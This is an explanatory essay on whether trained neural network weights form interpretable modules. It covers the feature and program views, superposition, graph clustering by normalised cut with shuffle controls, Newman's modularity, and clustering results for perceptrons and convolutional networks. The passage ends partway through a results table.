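# Do neural network weights form modules that correspond to interpretable features?

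## Two ways to read a trained network: as feature detectors or as a program

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small computing units joined by adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers over many examples until the network does its job well, so nobody writes down how the finished network works. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One hope, taken from engineering, is that the units fall into modules, which are groups with strong connections inside, weak connections to the rest of the network, and a recognisable job each. A person could then study the network one part at a time, as a programmer reads a large piece of software. Other researchers start from single units and ask what each one responds to. Researchers still disagree about how the two approaches fit together.

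### Neurons, layers and weights

Take a small network that sorts pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 brightness values. A neuron is one computing unit. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. For neuron $j$ with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and bias $b_j$:

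$$a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The last layer has ten units, one for each digit. The ten digits are the output classes, and the network's answer is the class whose unit has the highest value. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every picture.

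In a multi-layer perceptron, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Convolutional networks, long the usual choice for images, slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture to check for the same patterns at every position. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, called a channel, and "neuron" here means a whole channel when the network is convolutional. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). They alternate perceptron layers with attention layers, whose components, called attention heads, copy information from one token's position to another.

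Several common training techniques change which weights end up strong or weak. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, leaving a sparser network. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero. L2 regularisation penalises their squares, which mostly shrinks the largest.

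### The feature view and the program view

*Deep learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), a standard textbook, describes what the layers do in two ways. In the first, every layer represents the picture, in more abstract terms than the layer before. The first hidden layer finds edges by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels. The second combines edges into corners and long contours, and the third combines those into whole parts of objects. The network recognises the object from these parts.

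The second description treats each layer as the state of a computer's memory after another batch of instructions has run. A deeper network can run more instructions in sequence, and later instructions can use the results of earlier ones. The textbook suggests that activations may also hold bookkeeping information, like the counters a conventional program uses to track its progress and the pointers it uses to locate other data. This information would have "nothing to do with the content of the input specifically" but would help to organise the processing.

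Filan's Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), presents the two passages as competing frames for interpretability. The feature view holds that neurons, or at least directions in the space of activations, represent high-level features that people can understand. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a direction is a weighted combination of neurons in a layer. The program view holds that the network computes in several steps, and that some of the intermediate values describe nothing in the input. Filan mostly favors the program view.

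*Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), states the feature view boldly. It proposes that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that the typical neuron or direction is understandable. The team spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier. Their best example is a family of neurons that detect curves. Computer-generated images tuned to excite one of these neurons are full of curves. Rotating a picture that excites the neuron gradually reduces its activation, while the detector for the next orientation becomes active. The team also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and the copy behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence about curve detectors, but the claim about the typical neuron rests on experience with a handful of vision models, and Olah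 and colleagues themselves called it speculative.

A neuron from the same study, in a fairly late layer of InceptionV1, responds to cars and can be explained on either view. On the feature view, a high activation means that there is a car at that place in the picture. Researchers can check this by collecting the pictures that activate the neuron strongly and seeing whether they show cars. On the program view, the neuron stores the result of a step that takes the outputs of earlier window and wheel detectors and tests whether there are windows at the top of the region and wheels at the bottom. Later steps can then use that result. Researchers can check this explanation by following the weights into and out of the neuron.

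The two accounts of the car neuron are compatible, and Olah and colleagues would accept both, since they also hold that the connections between features form "circuits" from which one can read an algorithm. The accounts would differ for a neuron whose activation marked only that an earlier stage of the calculation had produced a result worth using. A programmer would call this neuron a flag, but someone looking for the thing in the picture that it detects would find nothing or settle on a wrong answer.

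Language models offer the closest real examples of this. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a literal counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When the model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to predict when a new line starts. It keeps a running count of the characters since the last line break, compares the count with the line width to estimate the room left, and compares that room with the length of the next word. When the researchers swapped in the internal pattern for a different count, the model's prediction of the line break changed accordingly. The multi-step part of the program view therefore fits this case well. But the count is also a fact about the text that a person can name, so it is an interpretable feature too.

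Researchers have also found pointers. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a language model that reads a story and tags each character as the first or second of its kind, whatever the character's name. The model keeps one copy of the tag beside a piece of information, as an address, and another at a later token, as a pointer. When the two match, an attention head fetches the information. This is much closer to the textbook's idea, though the tag still records which character came first in the story. The "attention sink", in which language models direct a great deal of attention to the first token of a text, may be less connected to content. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues set out to explain it in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). On this evidence, language models do bookkeeping, but it is less separate from the input than the textbook's wording suggests.

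### Neurons with several meanings

A well-known difficulty for the feature view is that some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle property and found none; the neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, to furry legs, and to shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that might fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that polysemanticity is still a pervasive problem in state-of-the-art models.

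The car neuron suggests one explanation. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than keeping it in a second clean car detector. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a picture, so later layers can usually separate the two signals, and the network needs fewer neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks generally store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons.

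Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can happen in a very small network. They trained the network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important, gave each its own dimension and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, or absent from most inputs, the network represented more than two, using directions that were not all perpendicular. An active feature then produced small false signals for some of the others, and the ReLU filtered out much of this interference. A linear version of the network, with no ReLU, never represented extra features in this way. These results leave open whether superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in large networks and how such neurons affect the feature view, since a defender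 can still say that features correspond to directions rather than to individual neurons.

### Why a program needs parts

Reading a network as a program is difficult at scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes networks as learned algorithms in which different parts carry out different steps. The components that designers built in don't match these steps well, because neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic and some representations appear to span several layers. Reading individual weights is also impractical. As Filan notes, modern networks have up to trillions of parameters, and one neuron can have more than 10,000 connections. If a network has no internal boundaries, understanding any one component requires accounting for a large fraction of the others. Researchers look for modules because finding their boundaries would let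 them study one subroutine and ignore most of the rest.

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a trained network to software. The weights correspond to a compiled program, the activations to its memory, and a neuron or direction to a variable. Olah argues that a program written as one giant function is unpleasant but possible to read, and that a program whose memory does not divide into variables with coherent meanings is far worse. On this argument, understanding a network requires features, while modularity only makes it easier.

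Olah's account of how reverse engineers work on software seems fair to me, but his argument depends on someone being able to find the variables.

Olah and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. A search for modules can begin from the weights alone, before anyone knows what any neuron means. That is its main attraction, even if Olah is right about which reading matters more.

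### What counts as a module

Filan's definition of modularity has two components. Structural separation means that the network divides into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Functional specialisation means that each group does some identifiable job. A network needs separation to have parts at all, and specialisation for studying those parts one at a time to explain anything. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) warned against inferring specialisation from separation, because groups found by clustering a network's connections may not match any division of its functions.

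A toy experiment shows that a network's modules can be separate without specialising. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside each module and a limited number between them. Each module sees one handwritten digit, and the network has to return one of the two digits, depending on whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). An obvious way to divide the work is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, odd or even.

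To measure structural separation they used a score called Q, which compares the connections inside groups with what random wiring would give. For two equal modules, with a fraction $p$ of the possible cross-connections present,

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

so Q runs from 0, when everything connects to everything, up to a limit of 0.5. Even above 0.4, which most people would call very modular, the modules specialised only weakly. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* by Béna and Goodman (2021), used modules of 100 neurons and three measures of specialisation. Two of the three began to rise only once Q passed 0.49, when fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections remained. The third rose sooner, but not by much until Q reached about 0.4. These are tiny networks with a structure imposed from outside, so they cannot tell anyone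 how often the mismatch occurs in ordinary ones. They do show that a clean-looking division in the wiring proves nothing about function.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report the opposite case in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at every time step, on eleven tasks from cognitive science. They then compared two tasks with nothing in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They tested for double dissociation, a standard from the study of brain damage. It requires that lesioning (switching off) one part of the network harms the first task but spares the second, and that lesioning another part does the reverse.

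Saha and colleagues found that in networks using tanh, a common activation function, most neurons contributed to both tasks. Switching off selected neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, because the damage to the other task outweighed any selective effect. When they instead searched for directions that each served one task and switched those off, the score rose to 0.47. The two functions were therefore separable, but any method that sorts neurons into groups would miss this kind of organisation. The study did not cluster the weights, so its result bears on whether functions occupy separate neurons, and only indirectly on wiring.

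### Three questions for a trained network

Neither half of the definition guarantees the other, so each needs its own evidence. The first question is whether trained networks that weren't designed to be modular contain clusters, which are groups of neurons with strong weights among themselves and weak weights to the rest. Researchers usually measure this with the normalised cut, which is roughly the share of each cluster's connection weight that is on connections to neurons outside it.

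If there are clusters, lesion experiments can help show whether they have identifiable functions. These experiments need to compare the damage from removing a cluster with the damage from removing random groups of the same size.

Filan found that clusters in image classifiers matter more to accuracy than random groups of neurons do, but do not seem to specialise in inputs with particular labels. Filan then looked for other evidence against the feature view. But a network can have good features without having a cluster for any output class. A three and an eight share most of their curves, for example, so the digit classifier could detect those curves once and use them for both digits.

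## Turning weights into a graph and dividing it into clusters

Looking for clusters requires a rule for what counts as a connection and a way to score how separate the groups are. Filan, Casper and colleagues took both from graph theory in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). A graph is a set of points (nodes) connected by lines (edges). Computer scientists already had algorithms for dividing graphs into tightly connected groups.

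### Neurons as nodes, weights as edges

In a multi-layer perceptron, each neuron becomes a node, and so does each input pixel and each output unit. Two neurons in neighbouring layers share an edge. Its weight is the absolute value of the network weight between them:

$$A_{ij} = A_{ji} = |w_{ij}|$$

For all other pairs of neurons, including those in the same layer, $A_{ij} = 0$. Pruning sometimes removes all of a neuron's weights, and Filan and colleagues leave such neurons out of the graph. Their standard perceptron has 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, so its graph has at most 1,818 nodes.

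In a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. One channel feeds another through one slice of a filter, often a 3-by-3 grid. The weight of the edge between them is the slice's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. For example, a slice whose three rows are each −1, 0, 1 has an L1 norm of 6. Filan and colleagues also tried the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) and got similar results. They left out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

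Many convolutional networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned factor $\gamma$. This step cancels the overall size of the weights in front of it, so the raw weights are a poor guide to how strongly one channel drives another. The graph therefore uses corrected weights. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the correction as

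$$w' = w \cdot \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the running standard deviation that the network keeps for the channel and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 2$, the slice above gets an edge of about 1.5 instead of 6.

### Scoring a division

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand. Input $x_1$ connects to hidden neuron $h_1$ with weight 1 and to $h_2$ with weight 0.1. Input $x_2$ does the reverse, and the connections from the hidden neurons to the outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ repeat the pattern:

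$$|W^{(1)}| = |W^{(2)}| = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The obvious clusters are $\{x_1, h_1, y_1\}$ and $\{x_2, h_2, y_2\}$. The first step in scoring them is to compute each neuron's degree, the total weight of its edges, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$. The inputs and outputs each have a degree of 1.1, and the hidden neurons each have 2.2 because they have edges on both sides. The volume of a cluster is the sum of its neurons' degrees, so each cluster has a volume of $1.1 + 2.2 + 1.1 = 4.4$.

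Write $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ for the total weight of the edges between cluster $X_i$ and everything outside it. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into $k$ clusters is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Four weak connections with a total weight of 0.4 run between the two clusters, so the n-cut is $0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 \approx 0.18$. A lower n-cut means cleaner separation, and Filan and colleagues call this absolute clusterability. Multiplying every weight in the graph by the same number leaves the n-cut unchanged. Published values need some care because the superseded first version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), notes that this n-cut differs from the standard definition by a factor of 2.

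Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives a probability. Imagine cutting each edge in the middle, so that each of the two neurons keeps a stub with the full weight of the edge. Pick one of the $k$ clusters at random, each with the same chance. Then pick one of the stubs in that cluster, with heavier stubs proportionally more likely. The stubs in cluster $X_i$ have a total weight of $\text{vol}(X_i)$, because an edge inside the cluster contributes two stubs and an edge that leaves it contributes one. The chance that the chosen stub belongs to an edge that leaves the cluster is therefore

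$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)} = \frac{\text{n-cut}}{k}$$

In the example this is one in eleven. It isn't quite the share of the network's total weight that crosses between clusters, because the procedure picks a small cluster as often as a large one.

Dividing by volume also prevents trivial partitions from scoring well. Separating a single output neuron cuts little weight, but all of that neuron's weight leaves its one-neuron cluster, so the cluster adds 1, the maximum, to the n-cut. Any other cluster within a single layer also adds 1, because neurons in the same layer have no edges between them.

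### Finding a good division

A computer can try all 31 ways of splitting six nodes into two groups, but there are far too many ways to split 1,818 nodes into a dozen clusters. Finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it both quickly and exactly in all cases. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem, then rounds the answer to assign each node to a cluster.

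It uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $D$ has the neurons' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To see why this matrix helps, give each neuron $i$ a number $f_i$. Then

$$f^\top L f = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} A_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

This sum is small when neurons with strong edges between them have similar numbers. If the numbers are $+1$ for one cluster and $-1$ for the other, and the clusters have equal volumes, the ratio $f^\top L f \,/\, f^\top D f$ is exactly the n-cut. Restricting the numbers to two values makes the ratio hard to minimise. When any numbers are allowed, the best choices are eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}L$, which a computer can find quickly. (An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.)

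The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute $L_{\text{norm}}$ from the edge weights.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each one holds one number per neuron.
3. Use these numbers as coordinates, so that each neuron becomes a point in $k$-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, a standard procedure that places $k$ centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.

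In the small network, the six eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1, 1, 1.82 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 gives every neuron the same number, so it can't separate them. The eigenvector for 0.18 is $+1$ on one block and $-1$ on the other, so the algorithm returns the two blocks as clusters. The n-cut of this division is also 0.18.

On real networks, the algorithm may not find the division with the lowest n-cut, so Filan and colleagues report the n-cut of the division it returned. K-means also starts from random centres, so different runs can produce different groups. Clustering was less stable for their largest image classifiers, so they used 100 random starts for those instead of the usual ten.

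### Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself

An n-cut is hard to interpret alone. The algorithm can use any unevenness in the weights to lower it, and a network with mostly zero weights will usually have a lower n-cut than a dense one, even if the zeros are placed at random. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the entries of each layer's weight matrix, which keeps the same weights in each layer but changes which neurons they connect. They cluster 50 shuffled copies and compare their n-cuts with the original network's. For convolutional networks, they build the graph first and then shuffle the edges between channels. A network has relative clusterability if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies.

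The comparison gives a p-value and a Z-score. The p-value estimates the chance that a shuffled copy would have an n-cut at least as low as the trained network's. With 50 copies, it is just under 0.02 if the trained network's n-cut is lower than all of theirs. The Z-score is the number of standard deviations between the trained network's n-cut and the average of its copies.

If we shuffle the small network's first layer so that $x_1$ sends a weight of 1 to both hidden neurons and $x_2$ sends 0.1 to both, the best division still pairs each hidden neuron with its own output. But 1.3 of the weight now crosses between clusters with volumes of 5.3 and 3.5, and the n-cut rises to about 0.62. The spectral algorithm does slightly worse, with an n-cut of 0.63, because it gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ identical coordinates, so k-means puts them in the same cluster.

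The original network can't pass the test, even though the difference looks convincing. Each layer's two strong and two weak weights can be arranged in six ways, so the network has 36 possible arrangements. Six of these, including the original, tie for the lowest n-cut at 0.18. Four of the six have the same two pathways from input to output, with the neurons relabelled. In the other two, both inputs connect strongly to one hidden neuron and the other hidden neuron connects strongly to both outputs, so the clusters are the front and back of the network. A random shuffle therefore matches the original's n-cut one time in six, which is far too often for that n-cut to be significant. Large networks have so many arrangements that such ties hardly matter.

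In a pruned network, the pattern of surviving connections could produce clusters whatever the sizes of the remaining weights. To check this, Filan and colleagues used a stricter control, shuffling only the non-zero weights so that the pattern stayed intact. The pruned perceptrons they tested also scored lower than these copies, so the sizes of the weights contribute to the clusters. These copies in turn scored lower than the fully shuffled ones, so the pattern of connections contributes as well.

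The stricter control is a narrower test and can miss obvious clusters. If pruning removed all the 0.1s from the small network, the network would split into two unconnected halves with an n-cut of zero. All the remaining weights would be 1, so shuffling them among the same positions would change nothing, and every shuffled copy would also have an n-cut of zero.

Neither control preserves each neuron's total weight. Some neurons in a trained network may have far stronger connections overall than others, and shuffling spreads that weight across other neurons. A trained network can therefore differ from its shuffled copies because its neurons form groups, because a few neurons have unusually strong connections, or both. A shuffle that preserved each neuron's total weight would help separate these explanations.

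### What the graph leaves out

Taking absolute values removes the signs of the weights. A neuron that adds two inputs and a neuron that subtracts one from the other look identical in the graph, although the first responds to overall brightness and the second to contrast. In a convolutional network, the L1 norm also discards the arrangement of weights within a slice. If the slice with −1, 0 and 1 in each row is rotated 90 degrees, it responds to horizontal boundaries instead of vertical ones, but its edge weight is still 6.

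The graph also does not include the neurons' biases. A neuron with a very negative bias might never become active, and its weights would then have no effect on the output, but its edges would still count in full.

The graph also does not depend on which inputs occur. The corner pixels of the standard handwritten-digit pictures are black, so their activation is zero. The digits therefore provide no training signal for the weights from these pixels, which keep their random starting values unless pruning or regularisation changes them. The clustering treats these weights like any others.

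Because this method ignores the data, the clusters can't be an artifact of which pictures a researcher chose. But the graph therefore shows which neurons could influence each other, and some of them may never do so in practice.

### When the score misleads

When Filan and colleagues trained networks with L2 regularisation, the n-cut was sometimes close to zero, which by definition is nearly perfect clustering. This happened because small groups of neurons had effectively lost their connections to the rest of the network. A group with no outside connections adds nothing to the n-cut, however small it is, and spectral clustering finds such groups first because the Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for every disconnected piece. Most of the network can remain in one large cluster with no clear divisions inside it. The team retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. That seems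 sensible, but it means their L2 results come from a selected set of runs.

The researcher chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and n-cuts for different values of $k$ aren't comparable because the maximum n-cut is $k$. Filan and colleagues mostly used 12 clusters. To see whether this choice mattered, they tested 40 pruned perceptrons with other values, comparing each network with 320 shuffled copies. The n-cut was lower than those of all the shuffled copies for 37 of the networks with 4 clusters, 40 with 7, 39 with 10, and none with 2.

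One possible reason is that a division into two can separate the early layers from the late ones. The score of that cut depends only on the total weight in each layer, which shuffling within layers never changes, so the network and its shuffled copies would get the same score. If a perceptron has five weight matrices, each with a total weight of 1, and is cut through the middle one, each side has a volume of 5, of which 1 crosses the cut, so the n-cut is 0.4. The measured averages were fairly close to this, between 0.31 and 0.33, although that doesn't prove that the algorithm cut the networks by depth. The example does show that a low n-cut can reflect the order of the layers, without any division of labour between groups.

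The most awkward problem is that one function can have many graphs. For any positive number $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's outputs the same, but changes the graph's edge weights and its n-cut.

The tangled version of the small network shows how much this can matter. Dividing the incoming weights and biases of both hidden neurons by 10 and multiplying their outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function, but it lowers the n-cut from 0.62 to 0.19, almost as low as in the original network. The n-cut falls because the tangled first layer now contributes very little to the graph and the tidy second layer dominates.

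The shuffle control would detect the problem in this case. The shuffled copies have equally small weights in the first layer, and 12 of the 36 arrangements score about as low as the original network, because a second layer that divides cleanly is enough for a low score. The control is less reliable when neurons within a layer have different scales, since shuffling mixes their weights together.

The problem becomes serious when training rewards a low n-cut, because rescaling alone could lower it. To prevent this in their experiments with such a reward, Filan and colleagues rescale every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias form a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, and they adjust its outgoing weights to compensate. If the small network has no biases, both versions of the tangled network then get the same n-cut, about 0.78. The length $\sqrt{2}$ suits a common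 way of setting initial weights, but it is still a convention, and another length would give a different n-cut. They describe this step only for that training method, so their other n-cuts depend on the scales that ordinary training happened to produce.

### Edges from activations

Researchers can also connect neurons that behave alike. Hod and colleagues ran networks on a validation set, a collection of examples kept apart from training, and recorded each neuron's value before the ReLU, because a strongly negative value might carry information that the ReLU would replace with zero. They weighted the edge between two neurons by the squared Spearman correlation of their values. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it is high if the inputs that excite one neuron most also tend to excite the other most, even when the relationship isn't a straight line.

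This graph is much denser, because any two neurons can have an edge, including two in the same layer. Two neurons that detect similar curves could be in one cluster even if no weight connects them directly. But correlations also depend on the pictures. A wheel detector and a window detector will be active together if most of the wheels in the data belong to cars, whether or not the network combines them. Squaring the correlations removes their sign, so neurons with a strong negative correlation also get a strong edge.

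Hod and colleagues also varied the scope of the clustering, using either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, with only its connections to adjacent layers. Whole-network clusters usually span several layers, and layers at different depths tend to represent different things, so they split these clusters by layer before examining them. When they tested what the resulting groups did, they found no clear difference between groups based on weights and groups based on activations, or between the two scopes. This is mildly surprising, since the weight-based graph is built without any data.

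### Newman's modularity and Watanabe's groups

Network scientists more often measure separation with Newman's modularity, $Q$, the score that Béna and Goodman used for their two-module networks. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, give the version for weighted graphs. In the notation used here,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta(s_i, s_j)$$

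where $m$ is the total edge weight and $\delta(s_i, s_j)$ is 1 if neurons $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The second term in the brackets is the edge weight to expect between two neurons if connections formed at random but every neuron kept its degree. $Q$ therefore has a baseline built in, whereas the n-cut needs shuffled copies.

For the small network, $Q$ is about 0.41. When all clusters have the same volume, the two scores carry the same information, because

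$$Q = 1 - \frac{1}{k} - \frac{\text{n-cut}}{k}$$

They diverge when the clusters are unequal, and their baselines also differ. The baseline in $Q$ preserves the degrees but ignores the layers, so it includes some expected weight between neurons in the same layer, even though a perceptron can't have any there. The shuffled copies preserve the layers but not the degrees.

The layer problem mostly disappears in recurrent networks, where neurons in one layer do connect to each other. Tomoda and colleagues computed $Q$ for such networks from the absolute weights and, separately, from the absolute correlations between activations. They trained the networks to keep two halves of the neurons statistically independent. On a task that required remembering two separate bits, the correlation-based $Q$ averaged 0.30, compared with −0.02 for networks trained without the independence objective. During training,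 modularity appeared in the correlations before it appeared in the weights, so a researcher who checked only the weights partway through could miss modules already present in the network's activity.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, had grouped neurons within each layer of a perceptron by whether they connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after. They objected that standard methods look for groups with many internal connections, whereas neurons in the same layer have none. Their method never puts a neuron in the same cluster as one it feeds into, while the clusters of Filan and colleagues can follow a pathway through the whole network.

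The procedure first reduces the weights to connections that are either present or absent, depending on whether their absolute value reaches a threshold. It then assumes that each group $c$ has its own typical sources and targets. The number $\tau_{c,i}$ is the probability that a connection into the group comes from neuron $i$ in the layer before, and $\tau'_{c,j}$ is the probability that a connection out of it goes to neuron $j$ in the layer after. If $\pi_c$ is the overall share of neurons in group $c$, the probability that neuron $n$ belongs to it is proportional to

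$$\pi_c \prod_i \tau_{c,i}^{A_{i,n}} \prod_j (\tau'_{c,j})^{B_{n,j}}$$

where $A_{i,n}$ and $B_{n,j}$ are 1 for connections that are present and 0 for those that are absent. The algorithm alternates between estimating these memberships and updating the probabilities. Thresholding discards information that the n-cut keeps, since a weight just above the threshold counts as much as one ten times larger.

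Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They merged three unrelated tasks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs, and trained one network on all of them. The method recovered the three parts. When the researchers added bundles of random connections between the tasks, the method still sorted the neurons almost correctly with as many as seven bundles, but began to fail at eight.

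They also wanted a modularity score for a whole perceptron. $Q$ didn't apply directly to their within-layer groups, so they built a second graph, in which the weight of the edge between two neurons is the number of neighbours they share, and computed $Q$ on that. In the merged tasks, networks with a higher $Q$ usually made smaller errors on new data, with correlations as strong as −0.61. The relationship weakened when the inputs of the three tasks strongly depended on each other. For networks trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities, the correlation was −0.03.

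## How strongly trained networks cluster

Filan and colleagues ran most of their tests on perceptrons that classify small greyscale images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, which has ten kinds of clothing in the same format. Each network trained for 20 passes over the data, then for 20 more while pruning gradually removed 90 percent of its weights. The team trained five networks with each setup, divided each one into 12 clusters before and after pruning, and compared it with 50 copies with shuffled weights.

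### Perceptrons

An even random division into 12 clusters would have an n-cut of about 11. Before training, the networks' n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4, because random weights are uneven by chance and the algorithm can use that unevenness to find a better division. Ordinary training lowered the n-cuts only a little. Pruning lowered them much more, and pruning combined with dropout gave the lowest values.

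| Data | Dropout | Pruned | n-cut of trained networks | n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | no | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| MNIST | yes | no | 9.97 | 10.30 |
| MNIST | no | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| MNIST | yes | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | no | 9.88 | 10.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | no | 9.70 | 10.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | yes | 8.69 | 9.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | yes | 8.11 | 9.13 |

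Each row gives averages for five networks, and all 40 networks had lower n-cuts than every one of their shuffled copies.

Pruning and dropout seem to lower n-cut in different ways. On MNIST without dropout, pruning reduced the trained networks' n-cut by 1.14, but it also reduced the shuffled copies' by 0.98. Most of the drop therefore comes from the number of zero weights, regardless of where they are. Adding dropout to pruning hardly changed the shuffled copies' n-cut but lowered the trained networks' by another 0.53, so dropout mainly affects which neurons the strong weights connect. Accuracy changed little, with all the recipes reaching about 98 percent on new MNIST pictures and 87 to 89 percent on Fashion-MNIST.

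However, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the first version of the study, reports that for MNIST networks trained without dropout, the stricter copies, which keep the pattern of surviving connections, clustered slightly worse on average than fully shuffled ones. The clusters in those networks therefore came from the sizes of the weights rather than from which connections survived pruning.

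Penalising weight size gave stranger results. None of the 20 perceptrons trained with L1 regularisation passed the shuffle test, and only 7 of the 20 trained with L2 did. After L1 regularisation and pruning, the MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 10.06, about the same as untrained networks, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72.

The L1-regularised networks probably fail the test because their shuffled copies score unusually low. L1 regularisation leaves only a few sizeable weights, and in the trained network these have to link up into pathways from the pixels to the outputs, since a strong weight that led nowhere would only add to the penalty. Shuffling would break these pathways into small pieces with almost no connections between them, and a network in such pieces scores close to zero. If so, we can learn little from the failed test about whether these networks contain real groups.

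### Convolutional networks

The perceptron results did not carry over well to convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues trained small networks with three convolutional layers of 64 channels each on the same two collections. The n-cuts started between 10.90 and 10.95, and the networks trained without L1 or L2 regularisation ended between 10.6 and 10.7. Only 3 of those 20 networks clustered better than all their shuffled copies. After pruning, none of the 40 networks across all training recipes did, and the shuffled copies usually clustered better than the originals.

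L2 regularisation without pruning was the exception. All ten networks trained this way passed, and on MNIST the average n-cut was 8.05, compared with 10.25 for the copies. I would not put much weight on this result, because a few nearly disconnected groups of channels would be enough to produce such a gap, and Filan and colleagues warn that L1 and L2 regularisation sometimes produce spurious clusters.

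They also trained 50 networks of a larger design, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Only 10 passed the test, and nine of those had both dropout and pruning. With those two techniques and no other regularisation, the average n-cut was 6.34, compared with 7.98 for the shuffled copies, a larger gap than in any of the MNIST perceptrons. Dropout is common in practice, but pruning during training is not, so the clearest clusters came from an unusual training method.

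The best evidence from ordinary networks comes from six image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Filan and colleagues compared each classifier with 100 copies whose weights had been shuffled. Five of the classifiers clustered more strongly than all of their copies, and the sixth, Inception-V3, clustered more strongly than 99 of its copies.

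| Network | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 5.0% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 4.2% |
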